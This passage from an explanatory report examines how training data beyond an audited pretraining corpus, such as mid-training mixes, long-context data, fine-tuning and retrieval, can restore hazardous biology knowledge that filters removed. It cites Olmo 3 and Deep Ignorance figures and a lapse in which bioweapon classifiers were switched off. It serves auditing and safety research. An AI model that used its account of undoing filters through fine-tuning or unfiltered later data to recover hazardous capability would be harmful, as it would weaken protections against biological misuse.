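# Training data that reaches a language model outside its audited pretraining corpus

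## What does an audit of a pretraining corpus show, and what does it leave open?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next token in a passage. A token is the unit of text the model reads, about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, and the data used for it is called the pretraining corpus, which often contains trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. Before training begins, some developers run a hazardous-data filter over the corpus to find and remove text on dangerous subjects, especially biological and chemical weapons. An outside auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the corpus and confirm that the filter worked.

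An audit of a pretraining corpus covers one dataset. The released model has usually learned from several others, and once in use it can read unfiltered web pages and documents. Even if the audited corpus is clean, the model may still have picked up unwanted material from these other sources.

### Why developers filter before training

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous questions or try to erase a subject through further training, called unlearning, but the knowledge tends to remain recoverable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says in its review of earlier work that removing a capability from a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) is extremely hard. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can rapidly undo unlearning, and that filtering the corpus is more resistant to fine-tuning.

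This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The tests measured biothreat proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because such content is hard to unlearn without damaging a model's other abilities.

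Most frontier developers now do some basic filtering of pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering as a promising safeguard but cautions that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that some developers have used filtering to justify releasing weights openly. If developers justify a release this way, outsiders will want someone to check the filtering.

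### What the auditor would see

Auditors today typically work through a public interface and rarely see training data, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a stricter practice and defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Secure access makes sense for a pretraining corpus because companies guard their data recipes from competitors and fear copyright suits, and because a folder of everything the filter removed is a collection of hazardous text.

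With that access, the auditor would look at the corpus, the filter and samples of what the filter removed and kept. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, starts with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Documents with two or more of them can go on to a classifier, a small model that scores each one for hazardous content, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold. An auditor can read the blocklist, rerun the code on a random slice of the raw data and compare the output with the developer's.

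A sample of removed text shows whether the filter discards the right things, but not what it missed. Chen and colleagues checked removed text by hand and found that the flagged documents matched what they had meant to remove. To find what the filter missed, the auditor has to read kept text, where hazardous documents are rare. If one kept document in 100,000 were hazardous, a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size that EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same study, gives for its filtering run, would contain about 4,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including any. Reading documents that scored just under the threshold would probably be a better use of the auditor's time.

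The samples should also come from the corpus itself. The classifier that did best on Chen and colleagues' artificial test documents did not help as a second step on real pretraining data, perhaps because real documents look different. Dangerous passages also turn up inside otherwise harmless documents, where a filter that judges whole documents can miss them. So even for the corpus it covers, an audit gives a good estimate but not a guarantee.

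### The stages of training

The pretraining corpus is used only in the first of several training stages. Each later stage starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, produced by the previous stage, so whatever the model has learned carries forward. The most complete public example is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data is published for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A present-day model may go through the following stages, in order.

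1. Pretraining. The model learns next-token prediction on the main corpus, which holds the great bulk of all the tokens it will ever train on.
2. Mid-training, also called annealing. The developer switches to a smaller and denser mix of code, mathematics, questions and answers and synthetic data (text that a model wrote or rewrote), usually while lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat it as a stage in its own right.
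3. Long-context extension. The model trains on long documents so that it can handle longer inputs. For Olmo 3 these came largely from a collection of scientific papers.
4. Continued pretraining. Someone, sometimes another company, takes an existing model and gives it more next-token training on new text. Many models skip this.
5. Supervised fine-tuning. The model imitates example answers that people or other models have written.
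6. Preference training. The model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one.
7. Reinforcement learning. The model acts in environments, which are tasks with their own materials, tools and scoring, and trains on its scores.

The last three together make up post-training. Real pipelines are messier than this list. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and then both again (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) had a final round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning and a merger of checkpoints. Frontier models now include mid-training, but developers have published little about how they do it, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

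### The corpus claim and the model claim

The auditor of a corpus can vouch that the developer filtered it. A regulator, or a company about to deploy the model, usually wants assurance that the model never trained on the material the filter removes. To conclude this from the audit, they must assume that the developer trained the model on nothing else.

Let *D* be the text that the auditor examined and *T* all the text that ever changed the model's weights. The corpus claim concerns *D*, and the model claim concerns *T*. If *D* holds no hazardous text, then *T* holds none either, provided that every document in *T* is also in *D* (*T* ⊆ *D*). *D* may also contain documents that are not in *T*. For example, Ettinger and colleagues publish both a large pool of cleaned pretraining text and the mix that they drew from it. For an auditor of pretraining, a pool free of hazardous text would be enough,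 since everything in the mix comes from the pool. If *T* contains even one document that is not in *D*, the audit no longer supports the model claim, though the claim may still be true because the extra document may be harmless, such as an algebra exercise.

The model claim is about training history and does not settle what the model can do. A model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources even if its training record is clean, and a large undocumented training stage might have taught it only to be more polite. Tests of ability address that question separately. If they find no dangerous ability, a clean training history gives a reason to believe that the ability is absent and that the tests did not simply miss it.

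Published statements tend to fall between the two claims. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google cites the filtering of its pretraining data as a reason to expect less harmful output from both pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints. That is reasonable as a statement about likelihood, but a reader could wrongly take it to cover everything the fine-tuned checkpoints learned from. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it filtered harmful content in pretraining, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card's section on post-training describes a dataset of problems from coding, mathematics, science "and more", but mentions no such filter. OpenAI may not have used one, or may have used one without reporting it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about what they do with their pretraining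 data.

### Text that changes the weights and text that the model only reads

Text can get past an audited corpus in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Some data outside the audited pretraining corpus still changes the model's weights. This includes anything the model trains on after pretraining, from a mid-training mix to a reinforcement-learning environment. If that data includes hazardous text, the claim that the model was not trained on such text is false, and every copy of the weights contains whatever the model learned from it. The amount need not be large. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Training them on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about 80 dollars of computing.

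Other text only passes through the model's input, usually through retrieval, in which software fetches a document at the time of use and adds it to the input. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, and the model claim stays true, but the model may answer a question that it could not have answered alone. EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biothreat proxy knowledge, but close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Retrieval is not unusual. OpenAI, for example, trained its gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool.

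Even the most thorough audit of training data can close only the first kind of gap. The second depends on which tools and documents people connect to the model, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot control that.

A document that a model only reads in a chat can later become training data. A user might paste in a virology paper, and if that user has agreed to let the developer train on conversations, the paper may end up in a fine-tuning set. Anthropic lists data from users who opted in among the training sources for its Claude 4 models, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces that list.

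### How gaps arise without bad faith

A developer could hide a dataset from the auditor on purpose, but most gaps need no such intent.

One ordinary cause is that different people often own different stages, with their own data and software. Even in Olmo 3, where everything is public, pretraining and post-training run on separate codebases and each stage has its own dataset. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model trained for safety from the pretrained checkpoint, through its own pipeline of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers then combined it with their main model by distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others. Someone who knows the pretraining filter thoroughly may never have seen the data for that second pipeline.

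Timing also limits what an audit can cover. Developers have to settle the main corpus before pretraining starts, so it is convenient to audit, but much of the later data does not exist yet. Developers buy some of that data. Besides user data, Anthropic's sources for Claude 4 include data-labelling services and paid contractors, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as trained partly on material from third parties and on information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Training itself produces other data. The second round of supervised fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1 used the best outputs of the model produced by the previous round of reinforcement learning, and an audit of the original corpus could not have included those outputs.

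A filter removes documents only from the data it is run on, so it misses a mid-training mix that another team assembles from public datasets or raw sources. That team will very likely have filtered the mix, but for other things. Mo and colleagues list the usual criteria as quality, topic diversity, low toxicity, educational value and little repetition. A clearly written paper on virology methods would pass all of these tests. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering their mid-training mix as well as their pretraining corpus. Their blocklist flagged about 9.4 per cent of documents in the mid-training mix, against 8.4 per cent in the pretraining corpus. An auditor who saw only the pretraining corpus could not have told whether the mid-training mix had been filtered.

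A case at Anthropic shows how a safeguard can miss a whole route for months. The safeguard was a set of classifiers that block dangerous answers from a model in use, but a filter on training data can miss a route in the same way. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports, based on the company's own risk report, that the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never went through the usual review. Anthropic later had a model go through every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous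 answers.

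## How much text does a model read after its main pretraining corpus?

After its main pretraining corpus, an Olmo 3 model reads additional text equal to roughly 3.5% to 7% of that corpus, depending on the version. For some other recent models, the share is a fifth or a quarter. Even 1% of a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens is 59 billion tokens, or about 44 billion words.

The size of a later training mix shows how much text an auditor leaves unread by checking only the main corpus, but size alone doesn't determine whether that mix can restore what a filter removed.

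### The size of each stage in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues give figures for each stage of Olmo 3's training. The model comes in two sizes, 7 billion weights (7B) and 32 billion weights (32B). The figures below are for Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | 7B Think | 32B Think | Share of main corpus (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | |
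| Mid-training | 100 billion | 100 billion, run twice | 1.8% per run |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 100 billion | 1.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion | 45.2 billion | 0.8% |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of answers | 200,000 pairs of answers | under 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 104,869 prompts | 0.1% to 0.2% |

The last two shares are estimates. In preference training, the team capped each sequence at about 8,000 tokens, so 200,000 pairs come to at most about 3 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model trains mostly on its own answers. The 32B run took 750 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 768,000 answers. At an average of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens per answer, that is between 8 and 11 billion tokens. The team later extended the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think,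 which by the same estimate trained on 24 to 34 billion tokens of its own answers. The prompts are at most 2,048 tokens each, so together they contain no more than about 215 million tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning uses more text than people often assume. For the 7B model, it involves almost as many tokens as the long-context extension, because the example answers contain long passages of reasoning. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers directly, has nearly as many examples (about 2.15 million against 2.27 million) but only 3.4 billion tokens. Instruct also starts from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, so it has learned from both sets. It is then trained on its own 260,000 preference pairs and 171,950 reinforcement-learning prompts.

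The team mid-trained the 32B model in two parallel runs, using the same data in a different order, and then averaged the two sets of weights. Counting both runs, the text the model read after its main corpus comes to between 6% and 7% of that corpus. Merging checkpoints can also transfer what one model learned to another.

Token totals need checking even when everything is published. Ettinger and colleagues list the finished 32B base model at 6.2 trillion cumulative tokens, but the stages add up to only 5.8 trillion. The higher figure probably includes the full 5.93-trillion-token pretraining mix, although the 32B run stopped at 5.5 trillion. The error is harmless, but at 0.4 trillion tokens it is larger than all of this model's later stages combined.

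### How the team chose the pretraining mix

The pretraining mix is 76% web pages, 14% scientific papers in PDF form and 7% code, and most of the rest is mathematics. To set the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on 3 billion tokens each, using a different blend of topics and sources for each model. They used the results to predict which blend would do best on a suite of tests, and chose that one.

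The winning blend was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics, technology and software. The suite's roughly two dozen tests include ProtocolQA, which the team lists among its measures of medical and laboratory knowledge. As one test among so many, it probably had only a slight effect on the mix, but that effect was to increase the share of laboratory text.

Within each web topic, the team also dropped the lowest-quality 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to about seven times. An auditor who samples evenly from the full pool of 9.3 trillion tokens therefore gives the same weight to pages the model was trained on about seven times and pages it was never trained on. Sampling from the training mix itself would be better.

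### Why the mid-training mix is denser

By the end of pretraining a model has read trillions of tokens of ordinary web text, and Mo and colleagues argue that more of the same adds little. So developers switch to text in which each token teaches more. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, general web pages fall from 76% to 22%. The whole mix breaks down roughly as follows:

- 32% web pages and scientific papers, picked for quality
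- 20% code
- 19% mathematics, all of it synthetic
- 14% questions with answers, also synthetic
- 8% "thinking traces", which are worked examples of step-by-step reasoning
- 6% instruction data, meaning requests paired with good responses

By the team's own labels, well over half of the mix is synthetic.

The size of a source also affects which training stage it goes to. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it had enough tokens to make a difference among trillions, and kept smaller valuable sources for mid-training. TinyMATH, a set of practice problems and solutions that the team generated from 7,500 existing problems, has 1.14 billion tokens. That would be 0.02% of the pretraining mix but is 1.1% of the mid-training mix. In a short trial with equal parts TinyMATH and web text, the model's score on a benchmark of competition mathematics rose by 13 points. Under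 the same rule, a small, specialised collection of biology texts would go to the later stage, where an auditor of the pretraining corpus would not see it.

To test each candidate source, the team continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the source plus 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with a model that had trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Sources that raised test scores went into full trials of 100 billion tokens, which the team ran in five rounds. They also fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains survived post-training. For mathematics alone, they considered 25 sources in 80 short runs.

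A trial mix with extra mathematics, code and reasoning, but without the question-and-answer and instruction data, scored 61 on mathematics against 57 for the final mix. However, its score on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology fell from 77 to 70. The final mix is a compromise between such results. Sources were selected for raising scores on ordinary benchmarks, and nothing in the procedure would penalize a source for teaching something dangerous.

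A training stage of a hundred billion tokens, 1.7% as long as pretraining, raised the 7B model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9. Its score on multiple-choice science questions rose much less, from 64.0 to 67.2. The mathematics gain may partly reflect practice with the format, since much of the new data resembles the tests, so it would be wrong to expect the same gain in factual knowledge.

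### How much of that mix would be new to an auditor?

About 37 billion tokens of the mid-training data come from sources that also supply the pretraining mix, namely the better web pages, some of the scientific papers and the ordinary code. The other 63 billion come from datasets outside the pretraining mix, although some of these are rewrites of text in it. CraneMath, for example, consists of mathematical web pages that Ettinger and colleagues rewrote using Qwen3, a model from Alibaba. The original pages are in the pretraining mix.

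One of the new sources is a web crawl of scientific, educational and general sites, collected between September 2024 and June 2025. The team kept the best 3% or so, which gave about 5 billion tokens for the mix. The web data for pretraining stops at the end of December 2024, so the pretraining corpus could not have included anything those sites published in the following five months.

The mix also includes thinking traces and instruction examples, which most people would consider post-training data. Together they come to about 14 billion tokens, roughly four times as much as the whole fine-tuning set of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. Some of the traces deal with biology and chemistry. Ettinger and colleagues included this material to prepare the model for post-training, and found that it also improved the base model's scores. An audit that separates base-model data from post-training data could easily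 look for this material in the wrong category.

Some of the instruction examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data come from Tülu 3, an older fine-tuning project at the same institute. The Tülu 3 team filtered some examples out of its released dataset, but the Olmo 3 team used an expanded set that restored them. Those examples were probably dropped for quality or redundancy, and reusing them was not wrong. However, a record stating that "the Tülu 3 data was filtered" would be true of the released dataset and misleading about what Olmo 3 was trained on.

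### Why the learning rate falls

At each training step, the software changes every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the model's error on the current batch of text would change if that weight changed, and *η* is the learning rate. A high learning rate lets the model move quickly from random weights to useful ones, but it also makes the weights fluctuate with the quirks of each batch. Near the end of training the developer lowers *η* so that these fluctuations shrink and the weights settle. This is called annealing, after the metalworking process in which slow cooling lets a metal settle into a more stable structure.

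There is no agreed formula for this decline, and Mo and colleagues describe its design as largely empirical. If the rate drops too steeply, the model stops learning early, and if it drops too gently, the extra computation brings little benefit.

Olmo 3's learning rate is raised again after pretraining. For the 7B model, it climbs to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ early in pretraining and falls to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ by the end. It rises again to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ at the start of mid-training, then falls linearly to zero. The long-context extension repeats this pattern. The average rate over mid-training is about a third of the pretraining peak, so the learning rate is not low enough to assume that late text barely changes the weights.

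Late text also has an advantage because little comes after it to overwrite it. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so they concentrated their search for leaked test questions on the mid-training and long-context data. If their reasoning is right, it presumably applies to other text too, and an auditor with limited time might learn more from a billion tokens of the mid-training mix than from the same amount of the main corpus.

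### Why long-context data favours whole papers and books

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Training on long passages takes a lot of computation, so developers usually pretrain on shorter ones and lengthen them later. Olmo 3 processed 8,192 tokens at a time during pretraining and mid-training, then 65,536 tokens (about 49,000 words) at a time during the long-context extension.

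To learn to use information from 100 pages earlier, a model needs training passages in which such distant information matters. Few web pages are that long. Based on Ettinger and colleagues' figures, the average web page in their pool has about 840 tokens and the average scientific PDF about 9,600. Joining short pages doesn't help, because they are unrelated and the team prevented the model from connecting text across document boundaries in this stage. That leaves papers, books, long reports and large pieces of code. ProLong, a separate recipe that Ettinger and colleagues describe, uses 20 billion tokens from books and code.

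Olmo 3's long documents are all scientific papers. The pool has 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, totaling 640 billion tokens, which the team calls the largest open collection for training on long documents. In an early test, a mix with two thirds long documents lowered the model's scores on ordinary short tasks by 2.5 points, while a mix with one third lowered them by only 0.8. The team settled on 34% long papers and 66% data from the mid-training mix. The 32B model therefore read about 34 billion tokens of papers.

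Nearly half of the paper text also has synthetic exercises inserted into it. The team's software picks out the most distinctive terms in a section of a paper, and an earlier Olmo model writes exercises about them. Some are questions about how often a word occurs. Others restate the passages around a term as a summary, a set of flashcards, a classroom dialogue or a simple paragraph for high-school students. This is a sensible way to teach a model to gather information from a long text. But if a hazardous paper had been in the pool, this step could have added a plain-language explanation of its key terms.

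Olmo 3's long papers come from the same crawl as the papers in its pretraining mix, so a hazardous-data filter on that crawl would have covered both stages, except for the inserted exercises. For some other models, one such filter would not cover both stages.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 and other recipes

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the technical report on its V3 model in 2024. According to Mo and colleagues, V3 was trained on a main corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens and then on about 120 billion tokens of long-context training. In its release note for V3.1, DeepSeek (2025) announced 840 billion tokens of "continued pretraining for long context extension on top of V3". DeepSeek's model card splits this into 630 billion tokens at a passage length of 32,000 tokens and 209 billion at 128,000. The company collected additional long documents to make the first phase 10 times as large as V3's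 and the second 3.3 times as large.

An auditor of V3's original training data would have seen none of these new documents, and they are a lot of text. For comparison, Zamba-v1, a smaller model in Mo and colleagues' survey, had only 950 billion tokens in its entire first phase of pretraining. As a rough illustration, if one token in 100,000 of DeepSeek's later data came from hazardous papers, that would be about 8 million tokens, or some 870 papers of the average length in Olmo 3's pool. The true rate could be far lower or higher, and DeepSeek has published nothing from which to estimate it.

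The table compares next-token training after the main corpus for ten models. It excludes fine-tuning and the other post-training stages. The figures for Olmo 3, Marin, K2-V2 and Apertus come from Ettinger and colleagues, DeepSeek's come from DeepSeek itself, and the rest come from Mo and colleagues.

| Model | Main corpus (tokens) | Later next-token training | Share of main corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
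| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion mid-training, 50 billion long-context | 2.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 100 billion mid-training twice, 100 billion long-context | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.8 trillion | 839 billion long-context | 5.7% |
| SmolLM2 (Hugging Face) | 10 trillion | 1 trillion mid-training, 75 billion long-context | 11% |
| Nemotron-4 (Nvidia) | 8 trillion | 1 trillion mid-training | 12.5% |
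| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 30 trillion | 5 trillion denser mix, "hundreds of billions" long-context | at least 17% |
| Apple's foundation model | 6.3 trillion | 1 trillion mid-training, 100 billion long-context | 17% |
| Marin 32B (Stanford) | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion mid-training | 20% |
| K2-V2 70B (LLM360) | 12.3 trillion | 2.7 trillion in four stages | 22% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 12 trillion | 3 trillion in two stages | 25% |

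These shares depend on where the main corpus ends, and developers draw that line in different places. Alibaba could reasonably count Qwen3's extra 5 trillion tokens as part of pretraining, and an audit of "the pretraining corpus" might then include them. An auditor should ask the developer to state exactly where the audited corpus stops.

The shares also include text that the model has read before. Most of the trillion tokens in Nemotron-4's mid-training are pretraining data in new proportions, with the better sources weighted more heavily. This repeated data is harmless for an audit, because a filter on the main corpus has already dealt with it. The audit still needs to cover the smaller remainder, which includes question-and-answer examples like those developers use in fine-tuning, and extra text in areas where the model was weak. Yi-Lightning, which is not in the table, likewise begins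 its instruction tuning during the last 12.5% of its main training.

Recipes differ even more in the size of single stages. For long-context extension, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 used fewer than 20 billion tokens, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used 400 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 used 800 billion. Meta's final annealing stage covered only the last 40 million tokens of Llama 3's training, according to Mo and colleagues, while Apple and Nvidia have run trillion-token stages.

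Developers also extend a model's context length at different stages. Meta did it before mid-training for Llama 3.1, and Alibaba did it after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3. GLM-4.5's developer waited until after supervised fine-tuning, then trained on 100 billion tokens of long-context data. An audit that ends at "the base model" would therefore cover the long documents used for Llama 3.1 but miss those used for GLM-4.5. The names of the stages can also overlap. DeepSeek's single block of 840 billion tokens is both "continued pretraining" and "long context extension", so an audit scope that listed only one of those terms would leave it unclear whether the block was included.

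### What the developers say about filtering

Ettinger and colleagues describe extensive filtering at every stage of Olmo 3. For web pages in pretraining, they removed spam and adult sites by address, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, and then duplicates. This cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

For the scientific papers, they also used language models to look for personal information. One model read the first page of each document, and a smaller one read the first 5,000 characters to identify the document type. This step removed 4.9% of the papers and left 148 million. A developer can therefore run a model on every paper in a very large collection, and could check for hazardous biology in the same way. However, a check that reads only the opening of a paper would miss a dangerous methods section further in.

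The later stages had filters of their own:

- **Mid-training:** the team selected by quality and licence and removed leaked test questions. From the thinking traces they removed empty, cut-off and repetitive examples, and they mention safety checks without giving details.
- **Long-context extension:** they measured how far a standard compression program could shrink each paper and threw out the most and least compressible 20%. This catches garbled or repetitive text and is blind to subject.
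- **Supervised fine-tuning:** they removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, wrong answers or mentions of other AI developers. They also dropped some chats that carried an "unsafe" tag.
- **Preference training:** they filtered the better answer in each pair and deliberately left the worse one alone, on the theory that a bad answer makes a useful contrast.
- **Reinforcement learning:** for the 7B model they removed problems that it could already solve too often, and they limited how many role-playing prompts could feature the same fictional character.

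None of these filters targets dangerous biology or chemistry, and Olmo 3's developers never claimed to have removed such knowledge. The "unsafe" tags come closest, but they apply to conversations, not papers. The most open training record available therefore doesn't include an example of a developer filtering hazardous data at every stage.

The search for leaked test questions comes closest to this. The team checked every document in the mid-training data for runs of words that also appeared in its benchmarks. Most of the leaks were in public datasets made by others, and some of these contained complete test sets. For one reading-comprehension benchmark, the team removed more than 60,000 training examples, many of them from Flan, a widely used instruction dataset built from benchmark questions. Removing the leaks lowered scores on some tests, made no difference on others, and raised the score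 on one mathematics benchmark.

The team can easily find test questions because it has an exact copy of each. It has no list of exact hazardous passages to match, so it would have to use keywords and classifiers to search the same public datasets for hazardous text.

For most of the other models in the table, the survey by Mo and colleagues gives sizes and types of data, which don't show whether anyone filtered the later stages for dangerous subjects. DeepSeek's two short documents on V3.1, the release note and the model card, don't mention any filtering of the 839 billion added tokens and describe their source only as "additional long documents".

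## Can a small later mix restore what the filter removed?

A small later mix can restore what the filter removed if enough of it is about the removed subject. In one study of protein models, extra training equal to less than half a percent of pretraining brought back almost everything a filter had removed. The evidence for models that write prose is less direct. O'Brien and colleagues put filtered models through a mid-training stage, but they filtered that stage's data too, so an auditor has to infer the effect of an unfiltered mix, the most worrying case, from related tests.

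### The filter and the models

O'Brien and colleagues measured biothreat proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts. The test's makers also collected 24,453 biology papers on the same subjects, which O'Brien's team used to build its filter.

They had a language model go through 15,231 of the papers and list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then asked it whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers. Some remaining terms are as broad as "bioinformatics". On a set of labelled documents that included web pages, this blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

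The classifier's job is to rescue harmless documents. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled examples. It scores long documents in chunks, and a single high-scoring chunk is enough to discard the whole document. The team used the two steps in three ways:

- The strong filter discards everything the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents.
- The weak filter passes flagged documents to the classifier, with a very low threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. It discarded 4.96% of annealing documents.
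- The extra weak filter works the same way with a threshold of 0.5. It discarded 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

Building the weak filter and running it on both stages took less than 1% of the computation that training took.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Half of the annealing mix was more web text. The other half included 11.45 billion tokens of scientific papers, 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The team made the mix rich in science so that the unfiltered baseline would do well on WMDP-Bio, and raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak for annealing. These choices make the annealing stage a fair stand-in for a mid-training stage that happens to contain a lot of biology.

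### What annealing did to the scores

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. It also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the four options together and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

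EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model card for the unfiltered baseline, gives scores for most of the suite. Lower scores mean less biothreat proxy knowledge.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before annealing | 38.3% | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Strong | Before annealing | 33.3% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
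| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Weak | Before annealing | 33.5% | 24.7% | 29.1% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% |
| Extra weak | Extra weak | 38.0% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| Strong | None | Not trained | Not trained | Not trained |

With this many questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so gaps of one or two points could be sampling error. The unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one differ by close to ten points on average, which is too much to be sampling error.

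Two models had the same strongly filtered pretraining, but one then had a strong annealing filter and the other a weak one. The weak filter let through about 4.4% of the annealing mix that the strong one would have discarded, or roughly 3.9 million documents. The average score hardly changed, at 30.4% against 29.9%. The model trained on more biology did better on general ability, averaging 57.9% against 55.5% over four tests, which gives developers a good reason to prefer the weak filter. But the classifier had cleared those 3.9 million documents as harmless. Ordinary biology in a later mix therefore does not seem to undo the filter, but the comparison does not show what hazardous text would do.

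The extra weak filter removed only a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter, yet had about 60% of the effect on the average score. Most of the relevant knowledge therefore seems to be in a small share of documents, and a later mix might not need many of them to have an effect.

Annealing without any filter raised the baseline's multiple-choice score by almost five points and its cloze score by only 0.3. Some of the multiple-choice gain is probably exam practice, since the mix contains a lot of question-and-answer text. The team checked this by training two finished models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on 98,764 more exam questions, after running the blocklist over the questions. Both models' scores rose by about two points. A small rise after a later training stage is therefore weak evidence that hazardous knowledge has come back.

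### The model that is missing

The last row of the table matters most for an audit. In that case, a developer filters the pretraining corpus, shows it to the auditor, and then anneals on an unfiltered mix. None of the 18 models EleutherAI lists in the suite has this combination. The team was asking whether filtering works, so it made sense to filter everything.

The extra weak filter flagged about 2% of annealing documents even at its stricter threshold. If those documents were of average length, the unfiltered mix held about a billion tokens of text that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not. The missing model would have trained on all of it, more than three times what the team later used in its fine-tuning attacks.

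Someone could still run the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues have published the strongly filtered checkpoint from just before annealing, along with an annealing mix. Their full training run of 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so annealing alone should take about 1,400. At 4 dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost less than 6,000 dollars.

During annealing, the team added text on the subject that was deliberately false. Another model had rewritten the 24,453 papers with wrong facts, which the team hoped would make it harder to teach the filtered models the right ones. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The team suspects that the biology-style text helped the models exploit patterns in the test. If so, a later mix can raise a test score without restoring any true knowledge, and an experiment that adds accurate text would need a control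 for that.

### Fine-tuning as a measure of dose

The fine-tuning attack is the closest available substitute. O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models further on the same 24,453 papers. They made two passes through about 150 million tokens of text, for a total of 305 million tokens, over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using a less compute-intensive method that trains a small add-on.

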